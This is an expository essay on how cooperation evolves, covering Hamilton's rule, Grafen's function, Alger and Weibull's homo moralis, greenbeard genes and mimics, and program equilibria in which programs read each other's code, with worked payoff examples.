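In the table, the formulas for Grafen's function are the same as those for the evolving population. A selfish evidential agent would also calculate these formulas if its beliefs about its partner matched the true pairing proportions. So when payoffs are not additive, the evidential model still predicts what evolves, but the model of a causal agent that weights its partner's payoff by r does not.

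A description in terms of values is still possible, because a causal agent could have Grafen's function as its utility function. The same weighted average defines *homo moralis*, a type of agent that economists have studied. But part of what such an agent values is the payoff it would get if its partner did the same as it does, and it does not care about its partner's welfare at all.

Okasha and Martens leave open whether Grafen's function would also work with several partners at once, competition among neighbours, or more realistic genetics. They also point out that r must stay constant. If r changed as the population evolved, the supposed goal would change with it, and saying that organisms pursue a goal would explain very little.

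### Which costs and which benefits?

Many biologists hold that selection produces organisms that act as if they were maximising inclusive fitness. Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, gave what he described as the first fully explicit argument for this belief, but Okasha and Martens note that the argument assumes additive payoffs. Hamilton's rule can hold without that assumption if biologists define cost and benefit by linear regression rather than taking them directly from the game's payoffs. The regression predicts each individual's number of offspring from its own type and its partner's type. The slope for its own type is −C, the slope for its partner's type is B, and selection favours helping exactly when rB > C.

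In the worked case, C is about 3.77 and B about 5.23 when helpers are very rare, so rB is 3.92 and helping spreads. At the stable share of one third, C and rB are both about 3.86. When nearly everyone helps, C is about 4.03 and rB only 3.73. The rule predicts the direction of change correctly each time. But the game's payoffs never changed, and C, the "cost" of helping, rose only because more of the population helped. An animal could not be aiming at a quantity built from C and B, because its aim would shift with the population.

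van Veelen, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Inclusive Fitness*, compare this regression method with a counterfactual one, which takes the cost and benefit of an act from what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. In the worked case, helping costs an agent 3 if its partner does not help and 10 − 5.2 = 4.8 if its partner does, so there is no single cost to put into the rule. With counterfactual costs, they find, Hamilton's rule agrees with the replicator dynamics when the gains from switching are equal, meaning that a switch changes payoffs by the same amount whatever the partner does.

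They object to the regression method's use of a straight line. The method always gets the direction of selection right, but it does so for any linear specification, so someone has to choose one. A criterion that can choose between two linear specifications will sometimes prefer a curved one. They conclude that the regression version of Hamilton's rule cannot be both always uniquely defined and generally valid. In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, van Veelen (2018) also points out that the rule cannot be violated when costs and benefits are defined by regression, but can be when they are defined counterfactually.

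Defenders see the generality as an advantage. According to *Natural selection. VII. History and interpretation of kin selection theory* (2013), the simple rule let field biologists form testable hypotheses about particular species, but theorists kept finding exceptions to it. The generalised version made these exceptions part of a broader way of framing social evolution.

More recently, van Veelen, in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, proposed dropping the insistence on two terms. The result is a family of rules, one for each model of how social behaviour affects fitness. In the game with d, the condition for help to spread has a third term:

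rb − c + d × [r + (1 − r)p] > 0

This version keeps b, c and d as fixed features of the game, so the problem the agents face doesn't change with the composition of the population. This makes it easier to use when comparing decision procedures.

Every version must also account for what van Veelen and colleagues call cancellation effects, which arise when relatives both cooperate and compete with each other for the same places. Help then gives one relative an advantage at the expense of another. For help to spread, cooperators must be more closely related to each other than to those they compete with. The same holds for copies of a program. If they compete only among themselves for a fixed number of places, one copy's gain is another's loss, even though r = 1 whenever two of them meet. Both a caring agent and an evidential one therefore need a payoff table that counts this displacement.

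### Is inclusive fitness a causal quantity?

Biologists can calculate the fitness of a helping type in two ways. The direct approach counts all the offspring that helpers have, including those that result from others' help. The inclusive approach counts how a helper's own behaviour affects itself and its relatives. With r = 0.75 and the standard payoffs, both give helpers an advantage of 1.5. In the direct calculation, helpers lose 3 by helping but receive 4.5 more from their partners than non-helpers do. In the inclusive calculation, a helper loses 3 and its partner gains 6, and the partner's gain is weighted by 0.75.

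Most biologists treat the direct and inclusive calculations as different representations of the same causal process. Martens (2019) disagrees in *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, arguing that the causal interpretation of the direct approach is ambiguous and that only inclusive fitness properly separates the causes at work. His argument rests on an analogy with causal decision theory as the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed it in 1972. The direct calculation resembles evidential reasoning because it credits helping with the 4.5 that helpers receive, even though helping does not cause a partner to help. The inclusive calculation resembles causal reasoning because it counts only what the helper causes.

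This is a good reason to prefer inclusive fitness as an account of how helping affects offspring numbers, but a weaker reason to think that the animal itself reasons causally. The weight r is still a correlation, included because a relative is likely to carry the same gene. The causal separation also depends on additive payoffs. When two helpers lose 1.8 each because their help overlaps, each loss results from both acts together, and Okasha and Martens note that it is unclear how to divide such a payoff between the two. Inclusive fitness therefore loses its clear causal meaning in the same games where maximising it gives the wrong prediction.

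### Parfitian filters

In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver who can predict people perfectly will rescue him only if he will pay once he is safe. By then, paying gains him nothing, so a causal agent would not pay. The driver therefore leaves such an agent to die, and only agents who pay survive.

*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls any situation of this kind a Parfitian filter and argues that natural selection is one. A lineage continues only if its members care for their young, just as the hitchhiker reaches town only if he is someone who would pay. The post contrasts two explanations of parental care: parents value both themselves and their children, or they value only themselves but selection has given them decision procedures that make them care for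 their children anyway. According to the post, both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the second is better because it assumes less. Everyone must already accept that people's decision procedures survived selection, so there is no need to also assume that parents value their children.

The post extends this explanation to morality. People often insist that an act is wrong even after an experimenter has removed every bad consequence from the story. According to the post, they are responding to benefits that do not come from the act's future effects, which feels to them like an obligation rather than a calculation.

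One commenter replied that selection more plausibly changed what people want and left their decision procedure nearly standard. On this view, the hitchhiker sincerely promises to pay, the driver can see from his face that he means it, and the hitchhiker later pays because breaking a promise would upset him more than losing the money. Parents likewise include their children's welfare in their own utility functions. The commenter allowed that artificial agents might need a new decision theory, but thought these human cases could be explained without one.

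The two explanations sometimes predict different behaviour. Suppose two relatives meet, and chance makes only one of them able to help. With the standard payoffs, helpers lose 3 in the half of meetings where they can help, and in the other half they gain 6 if their relative is also a helper. Their average advantage over non-helpers is ½ × (6r − 3), so selection still favours helping when r exceeds one half. An agent who cares enough about its relative will help. A selfish evidential agent won't, because its relative has no choice to make, and its own act is therefore not evidence that it will benefit. Parental care has this structure, since an infant cannot feed its parent in return.

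A selfish functional agent might still help, because it sets a rule for both positions, and a copy following the same rule would have helped it if chance had reversed their roles. It reasons the same way in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The selfish explanation of parental care therefore needs something like functional reasoning, and evidential reasoning is not enough. How a functional agent should treat a sibling or a child is less clear, because such a relative resembles it without running the same decision function.

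New kinds of help offer a better test. Suppose doctors develop an expensive treatment for a childhood illness that had no such treatment when today's parents were young. A parent who values the child will pay for it. A selfish parent who follows whatever rule would have benefited them as a child has no reason to pay, because their own parents could not have bought the treatment. Parents do pay for new treatments, which is evidence for the explanation by values. A defender of the decision-procedure explanation can reply that selection produced a crude disposition to help children in need, whether or not the help is new, rather than an exact calculation. But such a disposition is hard to distinguish from caring about one's children.

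## What is stable when partners cannot see each other's preferences?

Hamilton's rule and Grafen's function describe which behaviours spread when agents tend to meet others like themselves. They do not show whether agents who actually had Grafen's function as their goal would survive among agents with other goals. Alger and Weibull (2013) answered this question in *Homo Moralis* for the case where agents cannot see their partners' preferences.

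In their model, members of a large population meet in pairs and play a symmetric game. Each agent has a type, which is a utility function over its own strategy and its partner's. The function may be selfish, altruistic or envious, or it may make the agent favor one strategy whatever its partner does. Agents choose strategies according to their utility functions, but only the game's payoffs determine how many successors they have. Nearly all agents have the resident type, and a small share of mutants has another. Agents know their own type and how likely they are to meet each type, but not their partner's type. In equilibrium, each type's strategy maximizes its own expected utility given the mix of partners it faces. A resident type is stable against a mutant type if, once mutants are rare enough, residents earn strictly higher payoffs than mutants in every such equilibrium.

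The outcome depends on the index of assortativity, σ, which is the probability that a mutant meets another mutant in the limit as the mutants' share of the population shrinks to zero. For siblings, σ is ½, as in Hamilton's rule, whether each child inherits or learns its values from a randomly chosen parent. Unrelated people can also have a positive σ. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, a teacher changes the business ethics of 40 students in a class of 100, and graduates find half of their business partners among classmates. A student with the new ethics then meets another with probability ½ × 39/99, or about 0.2.

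### The stable weight

Alger and Weibull call an agent *homo moralis* if it maximises

U(x, y) = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x)

where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. At κ = 0 the agent is the selfish *homo oeconomicus* of economics textbooks. At κ = 1 it is *homo kantiensis*, which does whatever would pay best if everyone did it, in the spirit of Kant's categorical imperative. The formula is Grafen's, with κ in place of r.

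Suppose that a homo moralis plays the dilemma at the standard payoffs and expects its partner to cooperate with probability q. Its two options are worth

- cooperating: (1 − κ)(1 + 6q) + 7κ
- defecting: (1 − κ)(4 + 6q) + 4κ

The difference is 6κ − 3, so the agent cooperates when κ exceeds one half. The probability q cancels out, so the agent's expectations about its partner don't affect its choice.

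Alger and Weibull proved that homo moralis with κ = σ is stable against every type that would behave differently from it as a rare mutant, provided homo moralis has a unique best reply to each strategy that a population of its own kind could settle on. They also proved that a resident type is unstable if it settles on a single strategy that this homo moralis would not settle on. This second result requires the possible mutants to include, for every strategy, a type committed to playing it.

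The argument for the first part is short. A rare mutant meets another mutant with probability σ and a resident with probability 1 − σ. If residents play x and mutants play y, the mutants' average payoff is

(1 − σ) × π(y, x) + σ × π(y, y)

A homo moralis with κ = σ would assign this same value to playing y against x. The residents chose x because no strategy has a higher value, so a mutant can at best equal them, and only by acting as they do. At σ = 0.6, for example, residents with κ = 0.6 cooperate and get 7, while a rare defector gets 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4. If the residents had κ = 0.4 instead, they would defect and get 4, and a mutant committed to cooperating would get 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 4.6 and spread.

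The theorem restricts behaviour more tightly than it restricts motives. At σ = 0.6 and the standard payoffs, agents with κ = 0.55 and κ = 1 all cooperate, as do unconditional cooperators and altruists who value a partner's payoff at 0.6 times their own. The differences among them are neutral, meaning that selection does not act on them, because they do not change payoffs. For siblings at the standard payoffs, κ = σ = ½ makes every strategy equally good, so the first part of the theorem, which requires a unique best reply, does not apply.

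In other games, smaller differences in the weight κ change behaviour. In Hawk-Dove with V = 2 and C = 4, homo moralis plays hawk with probability ½ × (1 − κ)/(1 + κ). The probability is one half for a selfish agent (κ = 0), one sixth at κ = ½ and zero at κ = 1, so a population with the wrong weight is open to invasion. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7 for lone defection, 5 for joint cooperation, 3 for joint defection and 2 for lone cooperation, homo moralis defects up to κ = ¼, cooperates from κ = ⅔, and randomises in between. In this dilemma, homo oeconomicus therefore behaves like the stable type whenever σ is below ¼.

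Selfishness is harmless when the partner's strategy has no effect on one's payoff, because the right thing to do is then whatever is best for oneself. It is also stable when σ = 0. Alger and Weibull (2018) reviewed the wider literature in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and concluded that evolution favours homo oeconomicus only if preferences are private and the population is large and so well mixed that rare mutants almost never meet.

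An agent that can tell its interactions apart would have a separate weight for each, perhaps high in the family and low in the market. If people can also see which group a partner belongs to, Alger and Weibull's model predicts a positive weight within groups and none between them.

### A taste in place of a belief

Every agent in this model takes its partners' strategies as given, as a causal agent does. Homo moralis cooperates because of what it values. At the standard payoffs, with κ above one half and simultaneous choices, it cooperates even if it is certain that its partner will defect. A selfish evidential agent with accurate beliefs calculates the same numbers when κ = σ, but it cooperates only while it believes that its partner's act is correlated with its own.

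Suppose σ has been 0.6 for a long time and everyone has κ = 0.6. All cooperate and get 7. The population then begins to mix more widely, and σ drops to 0.2. The residents keep cooperating because their κ is still above one half. A rare evidential agent that knows the new σ expects 7 from cooperating and 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 from defecting, so it defects and earns 1.8 more than the residents.

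Selection will correct the residents' taste, but slowly. If agents with κ = 0.2 appear at 1% of the population, and successors are proportional to payoffs, these defectors need 19 generations to become the majority. The evidential agent adjusts as soon as it notices that the odds have changed. The same lag occurs in the other direction. If σ rises from 0.2 to 0.6, residents with κ = 0.2 keep defecting and get 4, while a rare evidential agent cooperates and averages 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 1 = 4.6.

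A fixed taste has one advantage when assortment is steady. Self-knowledge can lead an evidential agent to defect, but it does not reduce the taste's weight κ, because κ is not an estimate.

Homo moralis also helps when chance makes only one of two relatives able to help, while the selfish evidential agent does not. Alger and Weibull model this as a symmetric game in which each player chooses what to do in each role before learning which one it has. A partner with the same strategy would have helped if the roles had been reversed, so at the standard payoffs homo moralis again helps when κ exceeds one half. In this respect it resembles a functional agent, which sets one rule for both positions.

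### Homo moralis against the altruist

An altruist adds a fraction α of its partner's payoff to its own. At the standard payoffs it behaves like a homo moralis with the same weight, but in other games the two can differ sharply. Alger and Weibull describe a country where two people who make the same choice both get nothing. If they choose differently, the one who picks the first option gets 2 and the other gets 1. Everyone there picks the first option. A visiting homo kantiensis chooses each option half the time, because that would be best if everyone did it, and its hosts average 1. A selfish visitor and a full altruist would each pick the second option every time, giving their hosts 2.

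Alger and Weibull's theorem suggests that homo moralis would win a contest between the two. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, disputed this, beginning with a counterexample to the theorem. Two partners choose efforts x and y. Each partner's payoff is the value of a joint product, 2^1.75 × (x⁴ + y⁴)^¼, minus the square of its own effort. Equal efforts of x make the product worth 4x, and uneven efforts with the same total make it worth slightly more. With σ = ½, the stable homo moralis should make an effort of 1.5, which gives a payoff of 3.75. Akdeniz and colleagues introduce a mutant that likes efforts of 1.45 and 1.55 equally and tosses a coin between them. Mutants that always made one of these efforts would earn less than 3.75, but the coin-tossers average 3.75124 because two of them often make uneven efforts when they meet.

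The gain is tiny but enough to break stability. Akdeniz and colleagues proposed fixing this by admitting only mutants whose utility functions are concave where it matters, and so do not have two separate peaks like these.

In a second paper, *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023) now accept that the theorem holds as worded, because Alger and Weibull's definition of equilibrium has every agent of a type play the same single strategy. If strategies are effort levels, this excludes mutants that randomize between them. The paper's new objection is that the definition of stability requires residents to out-earn mutants in every equilibrium, which is automatically true if there is no equilibrium. In some versions of the effort game, no equilibrium exists in which all altruists choose the same effort, so homo moralis counts as stable against them without any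 comparison of payoffs.

Letting agents randomise or coordinate on different roles closes the loophole, but either change hurts homo moralis in its original form. In the extreme version of the effort game, only the larger effort counts, and each partner gets 4 × max(x, y) − x². For this game, Akdeniz and colleagues' 2020 formulas give these payoffs when σ, κ and α are all ½.

| What agents can do | Residents | Residents earn | Rare mutants | Mutants earn |
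|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise | homo moralis | 4.33 | effort of 0.5 or 2.5, by coin toss | 4.75 |
| Randomise | altruists | 5.00 | any fixed effort | at most 4.50 |
| Take roles | homo moralis | 5.50 | altruists | 6.50 |
| Take roles | altruists | 7.50 | homo moralis | 6.50 |

In the last two rows, a public signal assigns one partner a hard-working role and the other an easy one. An altruist in the easy role does nothing, because its partner's effort already serves both. A homo moralis in the same role still makes an effort of 1, because it imagines a partner doing as little as itself. This effort benefits nobody, and Akdeniz and colleagues observe that homo moralis gives up real payoff for a hypothetical one.

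One can redefine homo moralis to avoid this waste. The original agent evaluates each effort it might draw by supposing that its partner makes the same effort. The revised agent supposes instead that its partner uses the same lottery but makes its own draw, or follows the same plan for both roles. No rare mutant can out-earn the revised agent. But Akdeniz and colleagues prove that any equilibrium among such agents is also an equilibrium among altruists with α = σ, so the contrast between morality and altruism nearly disappears.

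Altruists and homo moralis can still behave differently, because altruists can get stuck on an option that homo moralis would leave. Suppose that two partners get 1 each for agreeing on one option, 3 each for agreeing on another, and nothing for disagreeing. Altruists may stay with the first option, since switching alone helps nobody. A homo moralis with κ = ½ values switching at ½ × 3 = 1.5 and staying at 1, so it switches.

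This work also qualifies the earlier result about relatives whose help overlaps. In that game, where assortment is 0.75, fixed helpers and non-helpers settled at one third helpers and an average payoff of 4.5. Agents who weighted their partner's payoff by 0.75 helped with probability 0.48, which seemed too often. But if organisms inherit a probability of helping, Alger and Weibull's formula for homo moralis also gives 0.48, and the average payoff rises to about 5.0. A few such organisms entering the population of fixed types would average 4.8 and spread. They do better because the help of two relatives overlaps less when each decides independently. Exactly one of them helps in about half of their meetings, compared with one meeting in nine among the fixed types. Weighting a partner's payoff therefore predicts behavior correctly when selection acts on probabilities of helping, though not when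 it acts on fixed acts.

### Neighbours who are also rivals

All of these calculations ignore competition for places, which can cancel the benefit of helping relatives. Lehmann, Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Does evolution lead to maximizing behavior?*, modelled a population divided into infinitely many patches, each with N adults. Offspring stay or move to a random patch, and compete for the places of adults who have died.

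Neighbours become related when offspring stay in the patch where they were born. In patches of N adults, if one adult per patch dies each period and offspring leave with probability m, the relatedness of neighbours is (1 − m) / (1 − m + Nm). With ten adults per patch, this is 0.47 when a tenth of the offspring leave and 0.09 when half do. Offspring that stay also compete with neighbours' offspring for the same vacancies.

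Lehmann and colleagues found no simple goal that individuals would appear to maximise in general. Whether a mutation spreads depends on how its bearers fare over many generations and how many of them share a patch at each point, which is hard to express as one individual's aim. When selection is weak, so that payoffs only slightly affect survival and reproduction, individuals behave as if they cared about three things: their own payoff, the payoff their group would get if everyone acted as they do, and how far they are ahead of their neighbours. Stable agents in a patchy population may therefore be both Kantian, because of the second concern, and competitive, because of the third. This local rivalry works against helping, since a cooperator who meets a defector ends up 9 behind at the standard payoffs.

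### Kantian concern in the laboratory

Experiments need more than simple tests of generosity to separate Kantian concern from ordinary altruism. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, show that both motives lead to the same choices when one person divides money with a passive partner and either was equally likely to be the giver. They therefore used games in which one player moves after seeing the other's move.

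The standard payoffs show why this helps. Suppose the first player has defected and the second must respond. An altruist with α above one half cooperates, because α times the partner's gain of 6 exceeds its own loss of 3. A homo moralis that would have cooperated as first mover defects. A partner with the same strategy would not have defected, so cooperating now would only lower its own payoff by 3. If κ is above one half, though, it would have answered cooperation with cooperation. A person who punishes unkindness would respond the same way to both moves, so a single game cannot distinguish the two.

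In van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment, each subject made choices in 18 games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six small trust games and six small ultimatum games. Subjects had an equal chance of moving first or second, and they also reported what they expected their opponents to do. Van Leeuwen and Alger then estimated each person's dislike of being behind, dislike of being ahead, and degree of Kantian concern, κ. An earlier experiment by Miettinen and colleagues (2020) also considered Kantian concern, but each subject faced only one sequential dilemma.

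The behaviour of most subjects was compatible with some Kantian concern, and including κ improved both the fit and the predictions of choices left out of the estimation. It contributed about as much as inequity aversion, altruism or reciprocity. In the 2021 draft, two types described the subjects well. Both had a Kantian concern, which one combined with a dislike of inequality in either direction and the other with spite, meaning a dislike of being behind and a taste for being ahead. In the published article, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) report two or three types, none described as spiteful, that all combine a Kantian concern with a dislike of being ahead, of being behind, or both.

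These results support the theory's prediction of mixed motives better than its account of where the motives come from. The subjects played anonymously with randomly chosen partners, so assortment was close to zero, and an agent with a separate moral weight for each kind of interaction should have given morality no weight in this one. A moral taste that evolved among relatives and neighbours and does not adjust to strangers could explain the mismatch. Akdeniz and colleagues (2020) raise the related difficulty that human groups do not seem to have been unusually closely related for primates, and that people are unusually good at working out what others want. If morality came from assortment combined with hidden preferences, humans would not be the species most likely to have it.

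The estimates of κ may also reflect evidential reasoning. Van Leeuwen and Alger asked subjects what their opponents would do, which guards against mistaking optimism for morality. But their model does not allow for subjects who think an opponent is more likely to cooperate if they do. A subject who reasoned this way and cared only about money would look much like a homo moralis in their data. An experiment could separate the two by changing how often subjects meet partners who choose as they do, and telling them about the change. Evidential subjects should respond at once, whereas subjects with a fixed Kantian taste should respond only to what they expect their partner to do.

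## Can recognising a cooperative partner survive forged signals?

Assortment helps cooperators by changing whom they meet. Recognition can protect them even when everyone meets at random, because a cooperator that can tell who will help in return gives up 3 only when it also stands to gain 6. In the 1960s Hamilton imagined a single gene that would give its bearers a visible label, enable them to notice the label on others, and make them help whoever had it. Such genes are called greenbeard genes because Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example of a label. *Selfish genetic elements*, a review of genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome, defines them by the same three effects. The bearers can be unrelated strangers, since they need to share only that one gene.

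### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson generalised the idea in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). He considered games with several evolutionarily stable strategies, some with higher payoffs than others, such as the game in which altruists could get stuck on an option that gives each of them 1 when another would give them 3. Suppose everyone has settled on the first option. Robson's mutant sends a costless signal, and it chooses the better option with partners who also signal and the worse option with everyone else. It never does worse than the natives and gets 3 whenever it meets another mutant, so the poorer convention cannot last.

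Forging the signal brings no gain in this game. A mimic that signals and then chooses the first option gets nothing from the signallers, who have all chosen the second.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder because a forger can gain there. Suppose a large population meets at random and contains three types. Marked cooperators cooperate with anyone who has the mark and defect against everyone else. Unmarked defectors always defect. Mimics have the mark and always defect. If x is the share of marked cooperators and z the share of mimics, the average payoffs at the standard values are

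- marked cooperators: 4 + 3x − 3z
- unmarked defectors: 4
- mimics: 4 + 6x

Marked cooperators earn more than unmarked defectors whenever they outnumber mimics. Without mimics, even a tiny group of marked cooperators can therefore invade a population of defectors, although its advantage is small at first. But mimics always earn more than marked cooperators, by 3x + 3z, because they receive the same help and never give any.

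Suppose the population starts with 10% marked cooperators and 0.1% mimics, and agents leave successors in proportion to their payoffs. After 20 generations, marked cooperators make up 66% of the population and mimics 17%. Four generations later, mimics are the majority. After 28 generations, 95% of the population are mimics and only 2% are marked cooperators. Everyone earns about 4 again, and the mark is no longer a useful sign of cooperation. Once the marked cooperators are gone, selection favours neither mimics nor unmarked defectors.

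A selfish causal agent that happens to have the mark will defect even if it isn't specialised for deceit. A mark can protect cooperation only if it goes with something that makes the agent cooperate when it has to choose, such as a preference for helping its own kind or an evidential or functional decision procedure.

### Green beards in nature

Biologists have long expected green beards to be rare because, as *Green beards in the light of indirect genetic effects* explains, any mutant that has the label but doesn't help has higher fitness and will spread. The usual way to avoid this is for a single gene, or several genes that are inherited together, to produce both the label and the helping.

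Fire ants have something close to this. Some colonies of the red imported fire ant have one queen and others have many. According to *Current Status of a Model System*, genetic surveys found only "B-like" variants of the gene *Gp-9* in single-queen colonies, while many-queen colonies always had "b-like" variants too. In many-queen colonies, workers that carry b kill young queens that lack it. This is a harming green beard, because its bearers favour one another by attacking those without it. Hamilton had suspected that a green beard would need "something like a supergene", and *Biased social chromosome transmission in males of the fire ant Solenopsis invicta* connects his guess with blocks of genes that chromosome inversions keep together. *Gp-9* itself may be only a marker for such a block. *GP-9s Are Ubiquitous Proteins Unlikely Involved in Olfactory Mediation of Social Organization* disputes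 that ants use the gene's protein to smell which ants carry b.

In budding yeast, cells with an active *FLO1* gene make a sticky surface protein and clump together, and the clump shields the cells inside it from alcohol and other poisons. The signal that identifies a cooperator is almost the same thing as the help it gives, so a mimic would have to display the sticky protein without sticking to other cells.

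The link is looser in the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. When food runs out, its cells gather into a single structure in which about 80% become spores and 20% die forming the stalk that holds the spores up. *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* describes an earlier candidate, the adhesion gene *csaA*, as one whose bearers cooperate with one another while cells without it cheat by producing more than their fair share of spores. But *csaA* does not vary among natural strains, so wild amoebae cannot use it to choose between partners.

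These cases show that green beards can exist, but they are weaker evidence that recognition explains much cooperation. *A polychromatic 'greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba* notes that, for most candidate genes that promote helping, there is little evidence that they explain the complicated ways organisms vary their cooperation between partners.

### Catching the mimics

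Few marks are impossible to forge, but cooperators may spot some of the forgeries. Suppose a marked cooperator recognises a mimic with probability q and defects whenever it does. When nearly everyone is a marked cooperator, they earn 7 each and a rare mimic earns 4 + 6(1 − q), so the mimic does worse if q exceeds one half. This is Hamilton's rule again, with q in place of r, so q times the benefit must exceed the cost.

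However, cooperators earn more than mimics only if they are already common enough. If q is 0.6, they must outnumber mimics by more than two to one. If q is 0.9, one cooperator for every eight mimics is enough. Below these ratios, the share of mimics keeps growing. Detection can therefore protect cooperation that is already established but may fail to restore it.

False alarms raise the threshold. If cooperators also mistake one genuine partner in five for a mimic, they earn only 4 + 3 × 0.8 = 6.4 with each other, and q must exceed 0.6. In general, a mimic must be less than half as likely as a genuine cooperator to get help.

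The economist Robert Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked how honesty could be an advantage among people who can partly read each other. His example was blushing, which gives a liar away and is embarrassing, but helps in situations that require trust if other people know that you blush. Some problems can be solved only by people who commit themselves to acts that will later look unattractive. In Frank's model, evolution favours tastes that help people solve such problems, and a mix of honest and dishonest people persists.

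The standard payoffs show how such a mix can persist when it takes effort to read a partner. Suppose a cooperator can give up 0.6 in payoff to find out for certain whether a marked partner is a mimic. Checking isn't worthwhile when mimics are rare, so cooperators stop and mimics prosper, but when mimics are common every cooperator checks and mimics earn only 4. These pressures balance when 20% of the population are mimics. A cooperator then earns 5.8 whether or not it checks, and mimics also earn 5.8 if three eighths of the cooperators don't check. Both types persist, and everyone earns 1.2 less than in a population made up entirely of trusting cooperators.

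The mix depends on how much a check reduces a cooperator's payoff. If checks did not reduce it at all, cooperators would always check and mimics would disappear. If a check reduced it by more than 1.5, checking would be worthwhile only when mimics were so common that cooperators earned less than 4, and cooperation would collapse.

### Signals that cost something

Another defence is a mark that lowers a mimic's payoff more than a cooperator's. When cooperators are common, a mark that lowers both payoffs equally leaves mimics 3 ahead, so the mimic's loss must exceed the cooperator's by more than 3. The cooperator's own loss must stay below 3, or it would do better to go unmarked. For example, if the mark takes 1 from a cooperator and 5 from a mimic, common cooperators earn 6, rare mimics earn 5 and unmarked defectors earn 4. The blush may be a mark of this kind, because a liar who wants to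 pass for honest must control a largely involuntary reaction.

Honest signals don't always require much effort from the sender. In an interview with Web of Stories, Maynard Smith discussed the story of Sir Philip Sidney, who is said to have given his water bottle to a wounded soldier. If the soldier benefits from asking for the bottle only when Sidney also benefits from giving it, their interests don't conflict, and a request that takes little effort can be reliable. Robson's game with two conventions is similar because both partners want to reach the better one. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector always wants its partner to mistake it for a cooperator, so the signal needs protection against forgery.

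### New marks for old

When mimics have made a mark useless, cooperators can start again with a new one. The old mimics lack the new mark, so the cooperators treat them as unmarked defectors and invade the population as the first handshakers did, until new mimics forge that mark too.

Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999), in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied this cycle with a signal that may be costly. They found that as mutations become extremely rare, cooperation occurs half the time on average, because a population of handshakers lasts about as long before mimics invade as a population of defectors lasts before a new handshake invades. When mutations were more frequent, cooperation could last for long periods in their simulations. Cooperation generally did better when its payoff was much higher than that of mutual defection and when a lone defector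 gained little extra. In some cases, though, raising the lone defector's payoff increased cooperation, which surprised them.

In tag-based models, each agent has one of several arbitrary marks, or tags, and may help only those with the same tag. At the standard payoffs, the formula for marked cooperators applies to each tag separately. Cooperators with a given tag earn 4 + 3(c − m), where c is their share of the population and m is the share of mimics with that tag. A red tag with many mimics can therefore be declining while a blue tag with few is spreading.

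A population with enough tags may always have some cooperation, even if no single tag lasts. This depends on how quickly new tags appear and how quickly defectors copy them. A model that makes every agent help its own tag, or that makes signals impossible to forge, as Topper's simulations do, leaves out defectors copying tags and will make recognition look safer than it is.

### Seeing preferences some of the time

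Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, asked how stable outcomes depend on the chance of observing a partner's preferences. In their model, individuals inherit preferences that may differ from the game's payoffs, which determine their success. Each individual observes its partner's preferences with probability p and otherwise learns nothing about them. If p = 1, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would earn the population more on average. If p = 0, stable outcomes are Nash equilibria under the game's payoffs, as with *homo oeconomicus* under random meeting. For outcomes in pure strategies, where nobody randomises, both results survive small changes in p, except that an inefficient equilibrium that is stable at p = 0 may become unstable with even the smallest chance of observing preferences.

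Mutual defection illustrates the exception. Suppose a small share ε of the population are newcomers who like helping one another and defect unless they recognise their partner as another newcomer. A newcomer meets another with probability ε and recognises it with probability p. It then cooperates, which lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises its partner's by 6. Because its partner recognises it equally often, newcomers earn 4 + 3pε on average, while defectors earn 4. Newcomers therefore have an advantage even if p is only 0.01.

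This looks much more favourable to cooperation than the earlier requirement that q exceed one half. The difference comes from the kind of error the observer makes. In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model an observer may be ignorant but is never deceived, so it can defect whenever it is unsure and lose nothing to exploiters. A cooperator facing a forged mark has been misled, and it hands over the 6 unless it catches the forgery. When cooperators that defect if unsure are common, they earn 4 + 3p, which is 4.9 when p = 0.3, and a defector earns 4. They are safe at any p, but they cooperate in only a fraction p of their choices.

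Many more outcomes can be equilibria when players know each other's strategies with certainty. In *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk*, Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman (2010) allowed players to learn each other's strategies by talking and to base their actions on what they learned. If players can observe the strategies with certainty, any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone can be an equilibrium, even if the game is played once. At the standard payoffs, that includes 7 each, 4 each and many unequal divisions.

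### Partners that can read each other's source code

Computer programs could come close to observing one another with certainty by reading one another's code. In the program version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program that receives the other program's code as input and outputs the player's act. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, but so is a pair of copies of the simplest cooperative program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Any different program earns at most 4 against it, while an exact copy earns 7. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to 1984, before Tennenholtz's paper.

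This gives even a selfish causal agent a reason to cooperate if it chooses a program rather than an act, because its choice of program affects how the other program responds. Once the programs are running, one program's act has no effect on the other's.

The exact-match program is a very narrow green beard. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that it would defect against a copy of itself with an irrelevant change, such as an added comment. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) constructed agents that use proofs about the other program's behaviour instead of matching its text. These agents cooperate with many programs that are written differently, and never cooperate with one that defects against them.

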